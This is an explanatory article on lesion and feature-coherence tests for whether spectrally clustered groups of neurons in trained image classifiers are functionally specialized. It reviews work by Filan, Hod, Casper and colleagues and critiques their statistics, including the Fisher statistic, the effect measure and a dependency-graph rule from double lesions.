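# Lesion and feature-coherence tests of whether clusters of neurons are functionally specialized

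## What do these tests ask, and what are the clusters they test?

Lesion tests and feature-coherence tests check whether a group of neurons in a trained neural network has its own function. A lesion test disables the group and measures what the network then gets wrong. A feature-coherence test measures whether the neurons in the group respond to the same things in the input. Researchers apply both tests to groups that an algorithm has identified from the network's connections, because strongly connected neurons don't necessarily share a function.

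Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, showed that structurally distinct modules can be only weakly specialized, so functional specialization has to be tested separately from wiring. They joined two modules of 25 neurons each, with dense connections inside each module and sparse ones between them. Each module received an image of one handwritten digit. To solve the task, it had to recognize its own digit and get one bit of information from the other module, whether the other digit was odd or even. The modules specialized only weakly, even when Q, the standard score for structural modularity, was above 0.4. In this setup Q cannot exceed 0.5, and by the formula Béna and Goodman give, a Q of 0.4 means that only about one in nine of the possible cross-connections exists. Specialization rose sharply only when the modules were almost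 cut off from each other. This is a toy model, and Béna and Goodman designed the modules instead of finding them in a trained network, so the result cannot be used to estimate how often ordinary clusters lack a function.

### Neurons, weights and channels

A neural network is a calculation arranged in layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by weights, adds up the products and a constant, and, in most of the networks discussed here, replaces a negative total with zero. The final number is the neuron's activation for that input. Training adjusts the weights until the last layer usually gives the right answer, such as which of ten digits an image shows.

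In the simplest design, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), every neuron feeds every neuron in the next layer. Two adjacent layers of 256 neurons, a size that recurs in this research, have 65,536 weights between them, and training doesn't label any of them. Convolutional networks, which were designed for images, slide small filters across the picture. Each filter produces a channel, which is a map with one activation for each position. The research on clusters counts each channel as one neuron.

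### From network to graph

A graph is a set of points joined by edges, and each edge can have a number for its strength. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) turns a trained network into a graph in which each neuron is a point. Edges join neurons in adjacent layers, and the strength of an edge is the absolute value of the weight between the two neurons, so weights of −3 and 3 give equally strong edges. In convolutional layers, each channel is a point, and the strength of the edge between two channels is the sum of the absolute values of the filter weights that connect them. Building the graph requires the trained weights but no data.

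Filan's doctoral dissertation, *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks* (2024), also describes graphs built from activations, where each edge is the squared Spearman correlation between two neurons' activations over a set of images. Spearman correlation compares ranks instead of raw values, so its square is high whenever one activation consistently rises or consistently falls as the other rises, even if the relationship isn't linear. Squaring removes the sign, as taking absolute values does. These graphs are much denser because neurons in distant layers can be correlated too.

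Whether clusters are built from weights or from correlations affects how informative a passed test is. A correlation graph groups neurons whose activations rise and fall together on the same images, so it is not very surprising if they respond to common features. The same finding would be more informative for a group built from weights alone.

One can cluster the whole network at once, or go layer by layer, using only the connections between a layer and its immediate neighbours. Filan does both with each of the two kinds of edge, which gives four clusterings of each network.

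### N-cut and spectral clustering

Suppose a network has six neurons in three layers of two: A and D in the first layer, B and E in the second, and C and F in the third. The edges A–B, B–C, D–E and E–F each have strength 4, the edges A–E and B–F each have strength 1, and the other two possible edges have strength 0. This looks like two chains, A–B–C and D–E–F, joined by two weak edges.

The n-cut (short for normalized cut) puts a number on that impression. The degree of a neuron is the total strength of its edges, and the volume of a group is the sum of its neurons' degrees. For each group, divide the strength of the edges that leave the group by the group's volume. The n-cut is the sum of these fractions over all groups. (Some authors halve it.)

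| Partition of the toy network | Edge strength crossing the border | Volumes | n-cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C and D, E, F | 2 | 18 and 18 | 0.22 |
| A, C, E and B, D, F | 16 | 18 and 18 | 1.78 |
| C alone and the rest | 4 | 4 and 32 | 1.125 |

Dividing by volume discourages the trivial solution of splitting off a single neuron. If C is a group on its own, all of its edge strength crosses the border, so it adds 1 to the score, the most any group can add. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) explains in an appendix that the n-cut divided by the number of groups is roughly the share of a group's edge strength that leads out of the group. For the two chains, that share is one ninth.

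Trying every partition works for six neurons, which can be split into two groups in only 31 ways, but not for a thousand. Finding the partition with the lowest n-cut is NP-hard, which means that no known method does it efficiently in general. Spectral clustering solves an easier version of the problem. It first gives each neuron a few real numbers, chosen so that strongly connected neurons get similar ones, rather than assigning each neuron directly to a group.

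Those numbers come from a matrix called the normalized Laplacian. The algorithm builds it by putting the neurons' degrees on the diagonal of a square table, subtracting the table of edge strengths, and dividing each row by that neuron's degree. An eigenvector of this matrix is a list of numbers, one per neuron, that the matrix only rescales, by a factor called the eigenvalue. The algorithm takes the k eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues, where k is the number of clusters wanted. In the toy network, the first eigenvector gives every neuron the same number, so it doesn't distinguish them. The second gives, up to scale, 0.75 for A, 1.00 for B and 1.25 for C, and −0.75 for F, −1.00 for E and −1.25 for D. K-means, a standard algorithm for grouping nearby points, then separates the neurons with positive numbers from those with negative ones, so each chain becomes a cluster.

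The researcher picks the number of clusters, k, and the algorithm returns that many even if the network has no natural divisions. Filan's functional tests use 16 clusters for smaller networks and 32 for those trained on ImageNet, a very large collection of labelled photographs. A cluster found in the whole network usually runs through several layers, as A–B–C does.

Researchers divide such a cluster by layer into subclusters before testing it. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* gives two reasons. Whole clusters are so large that disabling one would seriously damage the network whatever its neurons did. Early layers also represent different kinds of things from late ones, so a fair comparison should stay within a layer. In the toy network each subcluster is a single neuron, but a layer of 256 neurons split evenly among 16 clusters would give subclusters of 16. If a cluster does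 a job that takes several layers, the tests examine that job only in pieces.

### What the wiring shows by itself

Any uneven set of weights will cluster to some degree, so researchers usually compare a network with shuffled copies, which keep the same weights in each layer but put them in random positions. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* makes this comparison for small MLPs after pruning, which deleted the weakest 90% of their weights. All ten networks trained on pictures of clothing were more clusterable, as measured by n-cut, than every one of their 320 shuffled copies, and so were seven of ten trained on handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, only one of ten was, and five were less clusterable than all their shuffled copies. Results were more consistent for networks trained with dropout, which turns off neurons at random during training. Filan and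 colleagues later found that large ImageNet networks were reliably more clusterable than 99 of 100 shuffled copies.

These differences are real but small. The digit networks trained without dropout had an average n-cut of 2.00 with four clusters, compared with 2.04 for their shuffled versions. An n-cut of 2.00 means, on the reading above, that about half of a typical cluster's edge strength leads out of the cluster. The 2020 paper describes its networks as "still rather monolithic".

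Wiring was also a poor guide to what the clusters might be for. Filan trained networks on a mixture of two kinds of image, handwritten digits and sets of vertical lines to be counted. If separate regions of a network handled separate kinds of input, the mixture should have produced more clusterable networks than either kind alone, but its average n-cut was 7.96, between 7.36 for lines and 8.88 for digits. There was a hint of a connection in networks that had to add two different digits placed side by side, a task with two halves that can run in parallel. These networks were more clusterable relative to their shuffles than networks shown two digits of the same class, though not in absolute terms. Filan concedes at the end of the chapter on wiring that it has yet to demonstrate any functional relevance.

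### The idealized modular network

The tests concern functional specialization, which Filan distinguishes from structural separation as one of two parts of modularity. The n-cut measures only structural separation. *Detecting Modularity in Deep Neural Networks* (Hod et al., 2021) defines functional specialization as the extent to which parts of the network's graph can be represented as performing some comprehensible sub-task relevant to the overall task. This property is now called local specialization. In an example Filan borrows from earlier manual research, a car detector inside an image classifier combines the outputs of detectors for windows, car bodies and wheels.

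Checking the definition directly would require a person to study every group of neurons and decide whether its work makes sense, and that is hopeless for a large network. Hod, Filan, Casper and their co-authors instead imagine a perfectly modular network and work out what one could measure in it automatically. Their ideal network meets three conditions:

- Each sub-task is necessary for good performance on the overall task.
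- Only one group of neurons carries out each sub-task.
- Each group carries out only one sub-task.

Suppose a network must recognize wheels to be accurate, and only one group of neurons recognizes them. Disabling that group must then lower accuracy, because nothing else in the network can recognize wheels. This is the reason for calling a group important if overall accuracy falls when a lesion removes it. The argument needs both assumptions, because the lesion might do no harm if a second group also detected wheels or if the network could identify cars well without them.

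Coherence is based on the remaining condition, that a group has a single sub-task. Researchers often think of neurons as feature detectors, which become active when some feature is present in the input. If a group's only sub-task is detecting wheels, its neurons should all respond strongly to images with wheels. A group is coherent to the degree that its neurons are associated with the same feature or class of image.

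Both measures are proxies for functional specialization. The reasoning above predicts what the measurements would be in an ideal network, but the tests have to infer from the measurements whether a network is specialized, and that inference is not secure. A group of neurons can be important because it does several jobs at once, or coherent because it consists of near-copies of one neuron, which is a much less interesting finding than a working sub-routine. Neither score shows what the sub-task is.

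A group of neurons can also fail these tests despite being specialized. If the network has a backup for a group with a clear function, the group will look unimportant when it is lesioned. The case for coherence also relies on viewing neurons as feature detectors, a view Filan has doubts about. The dissertation favours a more computational view, in which some activations may be like the counters and pointers in an ordinary program, which help organize the calculation but are unrelated to the content of the image. A group that did only such bookkeeping would meet the condition of having one sub-task but could still fail a test for shared features.

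Nobody has settled what it means for neurons to share a function. In *Clustering units in neural networks*, Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022) call the definition and measurement of modularity an open problem. They treat the search for functional modules as a search for clusters of units that function similarly, which requires a definition of similarity between units. Coherence provides one possible definition. Importance doesn't require one, because it measures what the network loses when the whole cluster is removed.

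### Where the tests come from

Most of this work comes from one group of collaborators centred on the University of California, Berkeley. The 2020 paper included lesion experiments on a small clothing classifier, in which some subclusters clearly mattered for accuracy. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* superseded it in March 2021 and concentrated on wiring. In October 2021, Hod and colleagues addressed function in a separate paper, which introduced importance and coherence as a pair. The question in the original abstract was whether modern networks are "modular". A later version instead used local specialization in its title and abstract, a narrower term that doesn't cover wiring.

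*Graphical Clusterability and Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, a 2022 workshop paper by Casper, Hod and colleagues, combines the two lines of research and describes image classifiers as often both highly clusterable and locally specialized. Filan's 2024 dissertation has a chapter on each line. Its abstract is more cautious, saying that clustering finds some groups that are both important and coherent, but also others that have only one of these properties or neither.

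## What happens when a single cluster is switched off?

*Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* reports the earliest lesion experiments on these clusters, which used one small network. Switching off one group of about 50 neurons reduced the network's accuracy by 18.7 percentage points, while switching off a slightly larger group reduced it by 0.6. The paper gives the figures for every subcluster, so readers can check the reasoning from the trained network to the final verdicts.

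### The network and the lesion

The network is an MLP with four hidden layers of 256 neurons each. It sorts Fashion-MNIST's small greyscale images of clothes, shoes and bags into ten classes. The researchers trained it on 60,000 images, using dropout to switch off each neuron half of the time, and then pruned it. Ten networks trained this way correctly classified an average of 86.9% of the 10,000 test images.

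The lesion experiments split the network into 10 clusters, instead of the 4 used to measure clusterability, to give a finer-grained picture. For pruned networks of this kind, Filan and colleagues report an average n-cut of 6.46 with 10 clusters, which means that about 65% of a typical cluster's edge strength leads out of it.

The ten clusters formed 24 subclusters rather than the possible 40, because only cluster 2 has neurons in all four hidden layers. Cluster 2 is also by far the largest, with 46%, 53% and 41% of the neurons in the second, third and fourth hidden layers. Each subcluster is labelled by its layer and then its cluster, so 1-3 is the part of cluster 3 in the first hidden layer.

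To lesion a subcluster, the researchers set every weight leading into its neurons to zero and leave the rest of the network unchanged. Each lesioned neuron's total is then just its constant, so its activation is the same for every image. Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, define the lesion slightly differently, as zeroing the weights into or out of the neurons. Without retraining the damaged network, the researchers run it on the test images and subtract its accuracy from the intact network's. With 10,000 test images, a loss of one percentage point means 100 fewer correct answers.

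The 2020 paper takes the idea from neuroscience, where researchers learn about a brain region from patients with accidental damage to it. Lesions in a neural network are much easier to interpret because the experimenter chooses exactly which neurons to disable, and can restore them and disable others as often as necessary.

### Three criteria for importance

A loss of accuracy doesn't mean much by itself, since disabling enough neurons of any kind will eventually do harm. The 2020 paper therefore calls a subcluster important only if it meets three criteria:

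- The lesion costs more than 1 percentage point of accuracy, a bar that the researchers admit is somewhat arbitrary.
- The lesion does more damage than every one of 100 random control groups, each with the same number of neurons from the same layer.
- The subcluster contains at least 5% of the neurons in its layer.

The lesion removes all the neurons in one subcluster and no others. The random control removes the same number of neurons from the same layer, but takes a few from each of the larger subclusters. If the lesion does much more damage, the difference must come from which neurons it removed.

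The paper reports the result of this comparison as a p-value, and the smallest in its list is 0.0099. *Gumbel based p-value approximations for spatial scan statistics* gives the standard formula, r/(1 + R), where r is the real result's rank among itself and R random results. A lesion that does more damage than all 100 controls ranks first out of 101, so its p-value is 1/101, or 0.0099. If a single control does as much damage, the lesion ranks second, its p-value is 0.020, and it fails the test. This happened to subcluster 2-5, whose lesion lowered the network's performance by 0.27 points.

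Fourteen of the 24 subclusters did more damage when switched off than all of their controls. If the subclusters were no different from random groups, each would have a 1 in 101 chance of doing this, and the expected number among the 24 would be about 0.24.

### Nine important subclusters out of 24

| Outcome | Number | Subclusters, with percentage points of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| Important | 9 | 1-3 (18.70), 1-5 (10.24), 1-0 (5.52), 3-2 (4.33), 2-2 (3.50), 4-2 (2.79), 4-9 (1.36), 3-8 (1.27), 1-1 (1.05) |
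| Worse than every control, but under 1 point | 5 | 3-7 (0.85), 2-8 (0.63), 4-7 (0.49), 2-7 (0.33), 3-9 (0.16) |
| Neither | 4 | 4-8 (0.54), 2-5 (0.27), 4-6 (0.06), 2-9 (0.02) |
| Under 5% of the layer | 6 | 1-4 (0.05); the other five gained 0.01 or 0.02 |

Nine of the 18 subclusters that were large enough to count were important. This number depends a good deal on the arbitrary threshold of 1 point. It would have been 11 with a threshold of half a point and 6 with a threshold of 2 points. The size requirement didn't change the number, because lesioning any one of the six small subclusters did not do more damage than all of its controls. Lesioning five of them improved the network's accuracy by one or two images in 10,000.

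Lesioning subclusters of similar size can have very different effects. Subcluster 1-3 contains 24.5% of the neurons in its layer, and lesioning it caused a loss of 18.7 points, about fifty times the average loss of 0.37 points for its random controls. Subcluster 2-8 contains 24.2% of its layer, but lesioning it caused a loss of only 0.63 points, compared with 0.13 for its controls. Both lesions did more damage than every control, so both have a p-value of 0.0099. Only the size of the loss shows that the network can do without 2-8 but not without 1-3.

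The first layer's delicacy probably doesn't explain the harm from switching off subcluster 1-3, even though all the network's information about an image has to pass through that layer. Subcluster 1-0 is in the same layer and is very slightly larger, but switching it off lowered performance by only 5.5 points. The controls for 1-3 also came from the first layer, and switching them off did almost no harm.

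Switching off the controls did little harm in any layer. The largest average loss for any set of controls was 0.76 points, for groups containing 41% of the fourth layer. In the third layer, switching off a random 53% of the neurons raised accuracy by 0.19 points on average. The likely reason is dropout, which trained the network to cope with the random loss of half its neurons. Dropout doesn't prepare a network to lose a whole cluster at once, so it is fairly easy for the loss of a cluster to do more damage than every control in this network. Switching off subcluster 3-9 did so, although the network classified only 16 fewer images in 10,000 correctly.

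It is also unclear whether the first-layer controls included neurons with no connections. The published proportions for that layer fit a total of 204 neurons, not 256, presumably because pruning had removed every connection of the other 52. If the controls were drawn from all 256, about a fifth of each control group did nothing even before the lesion, which would make the first-layer subclusters look more important than they are. This bias would be far too small to explain a fifty-fold difference.

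So the clustering found groups of neurons that this network depends on, but overall accuracy cannot show what they are needed for. With 1-3 lesioned, the network classified 1,870 fewer test images correctly. The test set contains 1,000 images of each class, so the network could have stopped recognizing almost two whole classes of clothing, or it could have become worse at all ten.

The tally also comes from one network, with one set of starting weights and one choice of the number of clusters, so it does not show that three-eighths of subclusters are important in general. The 2020 paper describes these analyses as exploratory.

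### Switching off two subclusters at once

The same paper tries to find out how the important subclusters depend on each other, by lesioning them in pairs. It takes two important subclusters from different layers, with X in the earlier layer and Y in the later one, and measures the loss of accuracy when both are off. If ℓ stands for the loss, the added damage from lesioning Y when X is already off is

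δ(Y, X) = ℓ(X and Y) − ℓ(X).

Swapping the letters gives the added damage from lesioning X when Y is already off.

Lesioning subcluster 1-0 alone causes a loss of 5.5 points, and lesioning 2-2 alone causes a loss of 3.5. If their effects were independent, lesioning both would cause a loss of about 9 points, but the actual loss is about 20. Lesioning 2-2 after 1-0 therefore adds a loss of 14.6 points, about four times its effect in the intact network, and lesioning 1-0 after 2-2 adds 16.6 points, about three times its usual effect. Perhaps each subcluster can partly do the other's work, or perhaps a network that has lost one of them has less spare capacity.

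The nine important subclusters form 28 pairs whose members are in different layers. In 13 of these pairs, removing both subclusters lowered performance by at least a point more than the sum of the drops from removing each alone. In six, the combined drop was at least a point smaller than that sum, and in the other nine it was within a point of it. Single lesions would not have revealed how the effects combine, and they understate how much the network relies on some of its subclusters.

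The researchers adapt the earlier criteria to decide whether Y is still important with X off. Switching off Y as well must add more than 1 point of damage, and it must add more than switching off any of 50 random groups of the same size from Y's layer, also with X off. They then repeat the test with X and Y swapped. That makes 56 comparisons, and in about one of them the cluster would do more damage than all 50 random groups by luck.

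### From double lesions to a dependency graph

From these results the researchers try to work out which subclusters send information to which. Their reasoning is that if X sends information anywhere other than to Y, lesioning X should still do damage when Y is off. Likewise, if Y gets information from anywhere other than X, lesioning Y should still do damage when X is off. This gives four cases:

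| Is X still important with Y off? | Is Y still important with X off? | Conclusion in the 2020 paper |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | X sends all its information to Y, and Y receives information only through X |
| No | Yes | X sends all its information to Y, which also receives some from elsewhere |
| Yes | No | Y receives all its information from X, which also sends some elsewhere |
| Yes | Yes | No conclusion |

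In the first three cases, the researchers conclude that information flows from X to Y. Under this rule, 17 of the 28 pairs get an arrow in the dependency graph. Subclusters 1-0 and 2-2 do not, despite the pair's 20-point loss, because each remains important when the other is off.

The rule leads to contradictions. Subcluster 3-8 is no longer important when 1-0 is off, but 1-0 is still important when 3-8 is off, so the rule implies that 3-8 receives all its information from 1-0. The results for 1-3 and 3-8 follow the same pattern, so 3-8 must also receive all its information from 1-3. These conclusions cannot both be true, because 1-0 and 1-3 share no neurons and are in the same layer, so neither can pass information through the other. The results for 1-5 and 3-8 also follow the pattern, so the rule implies that 3-8 receives all its information from 1-5 too.

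The losses in accuracy help to show what went wrong.

| Pair | Earlier one off | Later one off | Sum | Both off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-0 and 3-8 | 5.5 | 1.3 | 6.8 | 4.6 |
| 1-3 and 3-8 | 18.7 | 1.3 | 20.0 | 17.8 |
| 1-5 and 3-8 | 10.2 | 1.3 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| 2-2 and 4-2 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| 3-2 and 4-2 | 4.3 | 2.8 | 7.1 | 24.2 |
| 3-8 and 4-9 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 2.6 | 1.1 |

In the intact network, lesioning cluster 3-8 lowers performance by 1.3 points. If either 1-0 or 1-3 is already off, lesioning 3-8 instead raises performance by about 0.9 points. So there is good evidence that 3-8 is useful to this network only while 1-0 and 1-3 are both working, which is possible because a cluster can depend on two others at once.

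A double lesion also can't show whether subcluster 3-8 receives information from 1-0. Subcluster 3-8 might need signals from both 1-0 and 1-3, which would reach it through the second layer, or it might receive nothing from 1-0. Suppose, for example, that 3-8 detected buttons and 1-0 helped a different part of the third layer detect sleeves. If the fourth layer needed both to tell a shirt from a dress, 3-8 would be useless without 1-0 even though no signal passed between them. Distinguishing these cases would require examining the weights along the route or recording what happens to the activations in 3-8 when 1-0 is off.

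For 1-5 and 3-8, not even the weaker conclusion holds. Lesioning 3-8 lowers performance by 1.3 points whether 1-5 is on or off, so the two look independent. With 1-5 off, subcluster 3-8 counts as unimportant only because at least one of the 50 random groups did as much damage. The rule does not distinguish this result from one in which lesioning 3-8 does no damage.

The same mistake affects the largest cluster. According to the 2020 paper, the subclusters of cluster 2 seem to send information to each other, as one would expect if clusters are internally connected. But lesioning 2-2 and 4-2 together lowers accuracy by exactly the sum of their separate losses. If all the information from 2-2 went to 4-2, and 4-2 had no other source, losing both should do no more damage than losing one. Lesioning 4-2 when 3-2 is already off lowers accuracy by a further 19.9 points, so 4-2 was still doing something.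 The test nevertheless counts it as unimportant, which by the rule means that it receives all its information from 3-2. It fails the test because a network without 3-2 is so fragile that lesioning a random group of the same size can do as much harm. These random groups are also large, and on average each contains about 41% of the neurons in 4-2.

Some arrows also depend on the arbitrary 1-point threshold. Subcluster 1-1 barely counts as important, because lesioning it causes a loss of 1.05 points. With 3-8 or 4-2 off, lesioning it causes a loss of about 1.0. The difference is negligible, but 1-1 now counts as unimportant, so it sends all its information to 3-8 and also all of it to 4-2 under the rule.

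The graph as a whole is not reliable evidence of how information moves through the network, though a few of its arrows may well be right. Switching off clusters 3-8 and 4-9 together lowers performance by 1.1 points, slightly less than switching off either alone, as expected if they were two steps in a single chain. Later work did not build on the graph. Hod and colleagues returned to single lesions and acknowledge that their method does not identify relationships between groups.

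## How are a network's clusters compared with random groups of neurons?

The 2020 lesion experiments produced a separate result for each subcluster of one small network. Hod and colleagues wanted to evaluate a clustering as a whole, and to do so for many networks and several measures of importance and coherence. They also compare each subcluster with random groups of neurons, but they combine the comparisons into a score called the Fisher statistic and report a second score, the effect measure. The two scores can disagree, and both depend on whether the random groups make a fair comparison.

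### From a lesion to a percentile

The procedure is the same for every measure, illustrated here with the loss of accuracy after a lesion. For each subcluster, the researchers draw 19 random control groups, matched for layer and size as in 2020. They lesion the subcluster and each control separately, then rank the 20 losses from largest to smallest. They skip subclusters with only one neuron and those that fill a whole layer, since every control for the latter would be the same group.

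If a subcluster is no different from a random group, it is equally likely to take any of the 20 ranks. The researchers turn the rank r into a percentile centred on 0.5, which works out as

p = (r − 0.5) / 20.

A subcluster that does more damage than all 19 controls gets 0.025, the next rank gets 0.075, and a subcluster that does less damage than all of them gets 0.975. Low percentiles therefore indicate importance. (For output entropy, where a low value is the sign of coherence, the ranking runs the other way.)

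Nineteen controls are too few to prove anything about a single subcluster. A random group has a 1 in 20 chance of outranking 19 others, so in a network with 20 subclusters about one should do so by luck. The comparison is coarser than the 2020 one, which used 100 controls, but it is good enough for Hod and colleagues, who mainly ask whether a network has more low percentiles overall than chance would produce.

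A percentile also omits the size of the damage, as the p-values used in 2020 did. Lesioning subcluster 1-3 of the clothing classifier lowers accuracy by 18.7 points and lesioning subcluster 3-9 lowers it by 0.16 points, but both subclusters would get a percentile of 0.025.

### The Fisher statistic

For a network with n subclusters, the Fisher statistic is the average of minus the natural logarithm of the percentiles:

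F = −(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ).

| Rank among the 20 groups | Percentile | Contribution, −ln p |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (more damage than every control) | 0.025 | 3.69 |
| 2 | 0.075 | 2.59 |
| 5 | 0.225 | 1.49 |
| 10 | 0.475 | 0.74 |
| 15 | 0.725 | 0.32 |
| 20 (less damage than every control) | 0.975 | 0.03 |

The average contribution expected by chance is 19.66 / 20, or 0.98, because the 20 possible contributions add up to 19.66 and a random group is equally likely to make any of them. The average would be exactly 1 if percentiles could take any value between 0 and 1. It is slightly lower because no percentile can be below 0.025, so no contribution can exceed 3.69.

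The logarithm makes the score asymmetric. A subcluster that does more damage than all its controls scores 2.71 above the chance value, while one that does less damage than all its controls scores only 0.95 below it. If a network's subclusters are split evenly between these two extremes, their average percentile is 0.5, as it would be for random groups, but the Fisher statistic is (3.69 + 0.03) / 2 = 1.86, which makes the network look specialized.

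A high Fisher statistic doesn't mean that most clusters passed. Hod and colleagues know this and still count such a result as positive, because the clustering has found some specialized subclusters even if the typical one is unremarkable. That is reasonable if the aim is to screen a network for groups worth studying. But the statistic can also be high when clusters merely vary more than random groups, with more at both extremes, and this can happen for mundane reasons.

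### From the statistic to a p-value

A Fisher statistic of 1.5 could arise by chance in a network with few subclusters. To find out how likely that is, the researchers multiply the statistic by 2n and compare the result with a chi-squared distribution with 2n degrees of freedom, which the product would follow if the percentiles were independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1.

The p-value depends on the number of subclusters as well as the statistic, so it can't be used to measure how specialized a network is. With 20 subclusters, a statistic of 1.5 becomes 60 on 40 degrees of freedom, which gives a p-value of about 0.02. With 100 subclusters, it becomes 300 on 200 degrees of freedom, and the p-value falls to about 6 in a million. For ResNet-18, an ImageNet classifier, one clustering has a statistic of 1.42 and a p-value of 0.0003, while another has a lower statistic, 1.29, and a far smaller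 p-value, 4 in a billion. The formula implies that the first clustering had fewer than 100 subclusters and the second more than 400.

The test is also one-sided. If lesioning a network's subclusters mostly does less damage than lesioning random groups, the p-value is near 1 and the result is "not significant", just as it is when the two do about equal damage.

Real percentiles come in 20 steps, so the chi-squared distribution is only an approximation. Statisticians call a percentile with this half-step correction a mid-p-value. Rubin-Delanchy, Heard and Lawson (2015), in *Meta-analysis of mid-p-values*, prove that the chi-squared calculation is conservative when there are enough independent, identically distributed mid-p-values. For a finite number they prove only a looser bound, which gives 0.15 instead of 0.02 in the 20-subcluster example. But that bound has to cover much coarser data than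 20 evenly spaced ranks. For those ranks the true probability is nearer 0.01, so the coarse percentiles aren't a serious problem.

The subclusters' ranks may not be independent. Subclusters in the same layer share no neurons, so if one contains the layer's few crucial neurons, the others cannot. This probably makes the test more conservative, because it limits how many subclusters in a layer can rank high at once.

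### Pooling five networks and correcting for 80 tests

Networks with the same design end up with different weights if their random starting weights differ, so the researchers train five networks per condition for everything smaller than the ImageNet models. They report the mean of the five Fisher statistics and the mean of the five p-values. The mean p-value is not itself a p-value. Five numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 rarely have a mean close to 0 or 1, so a mean of 0.1 is much stronger evidence than a single p-value of 0.1.

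The correction uses the Bates distribution, which describes the average of several independent, uniformly distributed numbers. For five p-values with an average a of at most 0.2, the pooled p-value is (5a)⁵ / 120. An average of 0.1 therefore gives a pooled p-value of about 0.0003.

The researchers could have used Fisher's method again at this step, but it is sensitive to a single extreme result. If one network had a p-value of one in ten billion and the other four had 0.5, Fisher's method would give a pooled p-value of about 1 in 7 million because of that one network. The average would be 0.4, which the Bates correction turns into 0.23. Averaging with this correction is the better choice for testing a claim about a kind of network rather than one lucky example.

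The paper's footnote misprints the exponent in the Bates formula as n − 1, where the standard formula has n. For five networks, the printed version cannot give a p-value above 0.12. Hod and colleagues report pooled values as high as 1.00, so the mistake is evidently in the footnote and not in the calculation.

Applying four measures to five networks, each clustered in four ways, takes 80 tests. Even if no clustering were better than random, about four of these tests would have p-values below 0.05. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure deals with this by controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the j-th with j × 0.05 / 80. The largest p-value that is no greater than its threshold becomes the cut-off, and every result with a p-value at or below it counts as significant.

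In this case the cut-off was 0.025. Forty of the 80 p-values were at or below it, and the threshold for the fortieth is 40 × 0.05 / 80 = 0.025. If the procedure's assumptions hold, at most about two of those 40 should be false positives. One assumption is that the tests are independent, but they can't be entirely, because the researchers cluster the same networks in four ways and take both lesion measures from the same lesions. This matters little for the many p-values below one in a million, but more for the handful between 0.01 and 0.025.

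### The effect measure

The Fisher statistic depends only on ranks, so Hod and colleagues add a score that takes account of size. Let x be the damage from lesioning a subcluster and m the average damage from lesioning its controls. The effect measure is the mean, over all subclusters, of

2x / (x + m).

The effect measure equals 1 when x and m are equal, 0 when the subcluster does no damage, and nearly 2 when it does far more damage than its controls. Near 1, its excess over 1 is about half the relative difference between x and m, so a value of 1.05 means the subcluster does about 10% more damage than the controls. The ratio x / m would be easier to read, but it is undefined when the controls do no damage.

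A score capped at 2 compresses large differences. In the 2020 network, lesioning subcluster 1-3 did about fifty times as much damage as lesioning its controls, and would score 1.96. Lesioning subcluster 2-8 did about five times as much damage as lesioning its controls, and would score 1.66.

A lesion can improve accuracy slightly, which makes x negative, and the researchers then replace x with 0. The stated rule doesn't do the same for m, the controls' average, which can also be negative. It was negative for subcluster 3-2 in the 2020 network, so that subcluster would score 2.09, above the supposed maximum.

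The effect measure and the Fisher statistic can easily support opposite conclusions. Suppose a network has 20 subclusters, and lesioning any control group lowers accuracy by about 1 point. Lesioning eight of the subclusters lowers it by 1.5 points each, more than any control, and lesioning the other twelve lowers it by 0.2 points each, less than any control. The Fisher statistic is then 1.49, which is significant at about 0.02, but the effect measure is 0.68, which suggests that the subclusters matter less than random groups. Hod and colleagues report almost the same scores, 1.50 and 0.68, for one clustering of a VGG classifier trained on CIFAR-10, though many other patterns of damage would produce the same numbers.

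Another difficulty is that 2x / (x + m) is concave in x, so extra damage raises a subcluster's score by less than an equal reduction in damage lowers it. A subcluster that is no different from its controls will therefore average below 1.

Suppose that lesioning any group in a network, whether a subcluster or a control, lowers performance by either 0 or 2 points with equal probability. The average drop for controls is 1 point. A subcluster scores 0 if lesioning it causes no drop and 4/3 if it causes a 2-point drop, so the average score is 0.67, even though the subclusters behave exactly like random groups. When damage varies less, the average score falls below 1 by about a quarter of the squared ratio of the damage's standard deviation to its mean. If the standard deviation is half the mean, the average score expected by chance is about 0.94.

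So 1 is the wrong benchmark. An effect measure above 1 is stronger evidence of importance than it looks, and a measure below 1 may not be evidence of unimportance. For output entropy the error is in the opposite direction, because a score below 1 counts as coherence. The bias should be small where the controls are very similar, and large for lesions that usually have no effect but occasionally do serious harm. Researchers could find the right benchmark without new experiments by treating each control in turn as the subcluster and scoring it against the other 18.

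### What the random groups leave unmatched

Matching the controls to the subcluster for layer and size rules out those two explanations for a difference in damage. The controls may still differ from the subcluster in weight strength, connections to other layers and activity, which could also explain a difference in damage.

Weight strength is the most worrying confound in these comparisons. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) reports lesions of single units in AlexNet-Places, a network that classifies scenes. A unit's L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of its weights, stood out as the attribute that tracked the loss of overall accuracy. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) describes a similar pattern in 20 networks. The further a unit's incoming weights had moved from their random starting distribution during training, the more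 accuracy the network tended to lose without that unit.

Spectral clustering of a weight graph uses the same absolute values that make up the norm, so it may tend to group strongly weighted neurons together and weakly weighted ones together. Random groups would contain a mixture of both, so lesioning them would do less damage than lesioning the strong subclusters and more than lesioning the weak ones. In the extreme case, this produces the Fisher statistic of 1.86 from the earlier example, even though no subcluster has its own sub-task. Controls that match only layer and size can't show whether this happens in practice.

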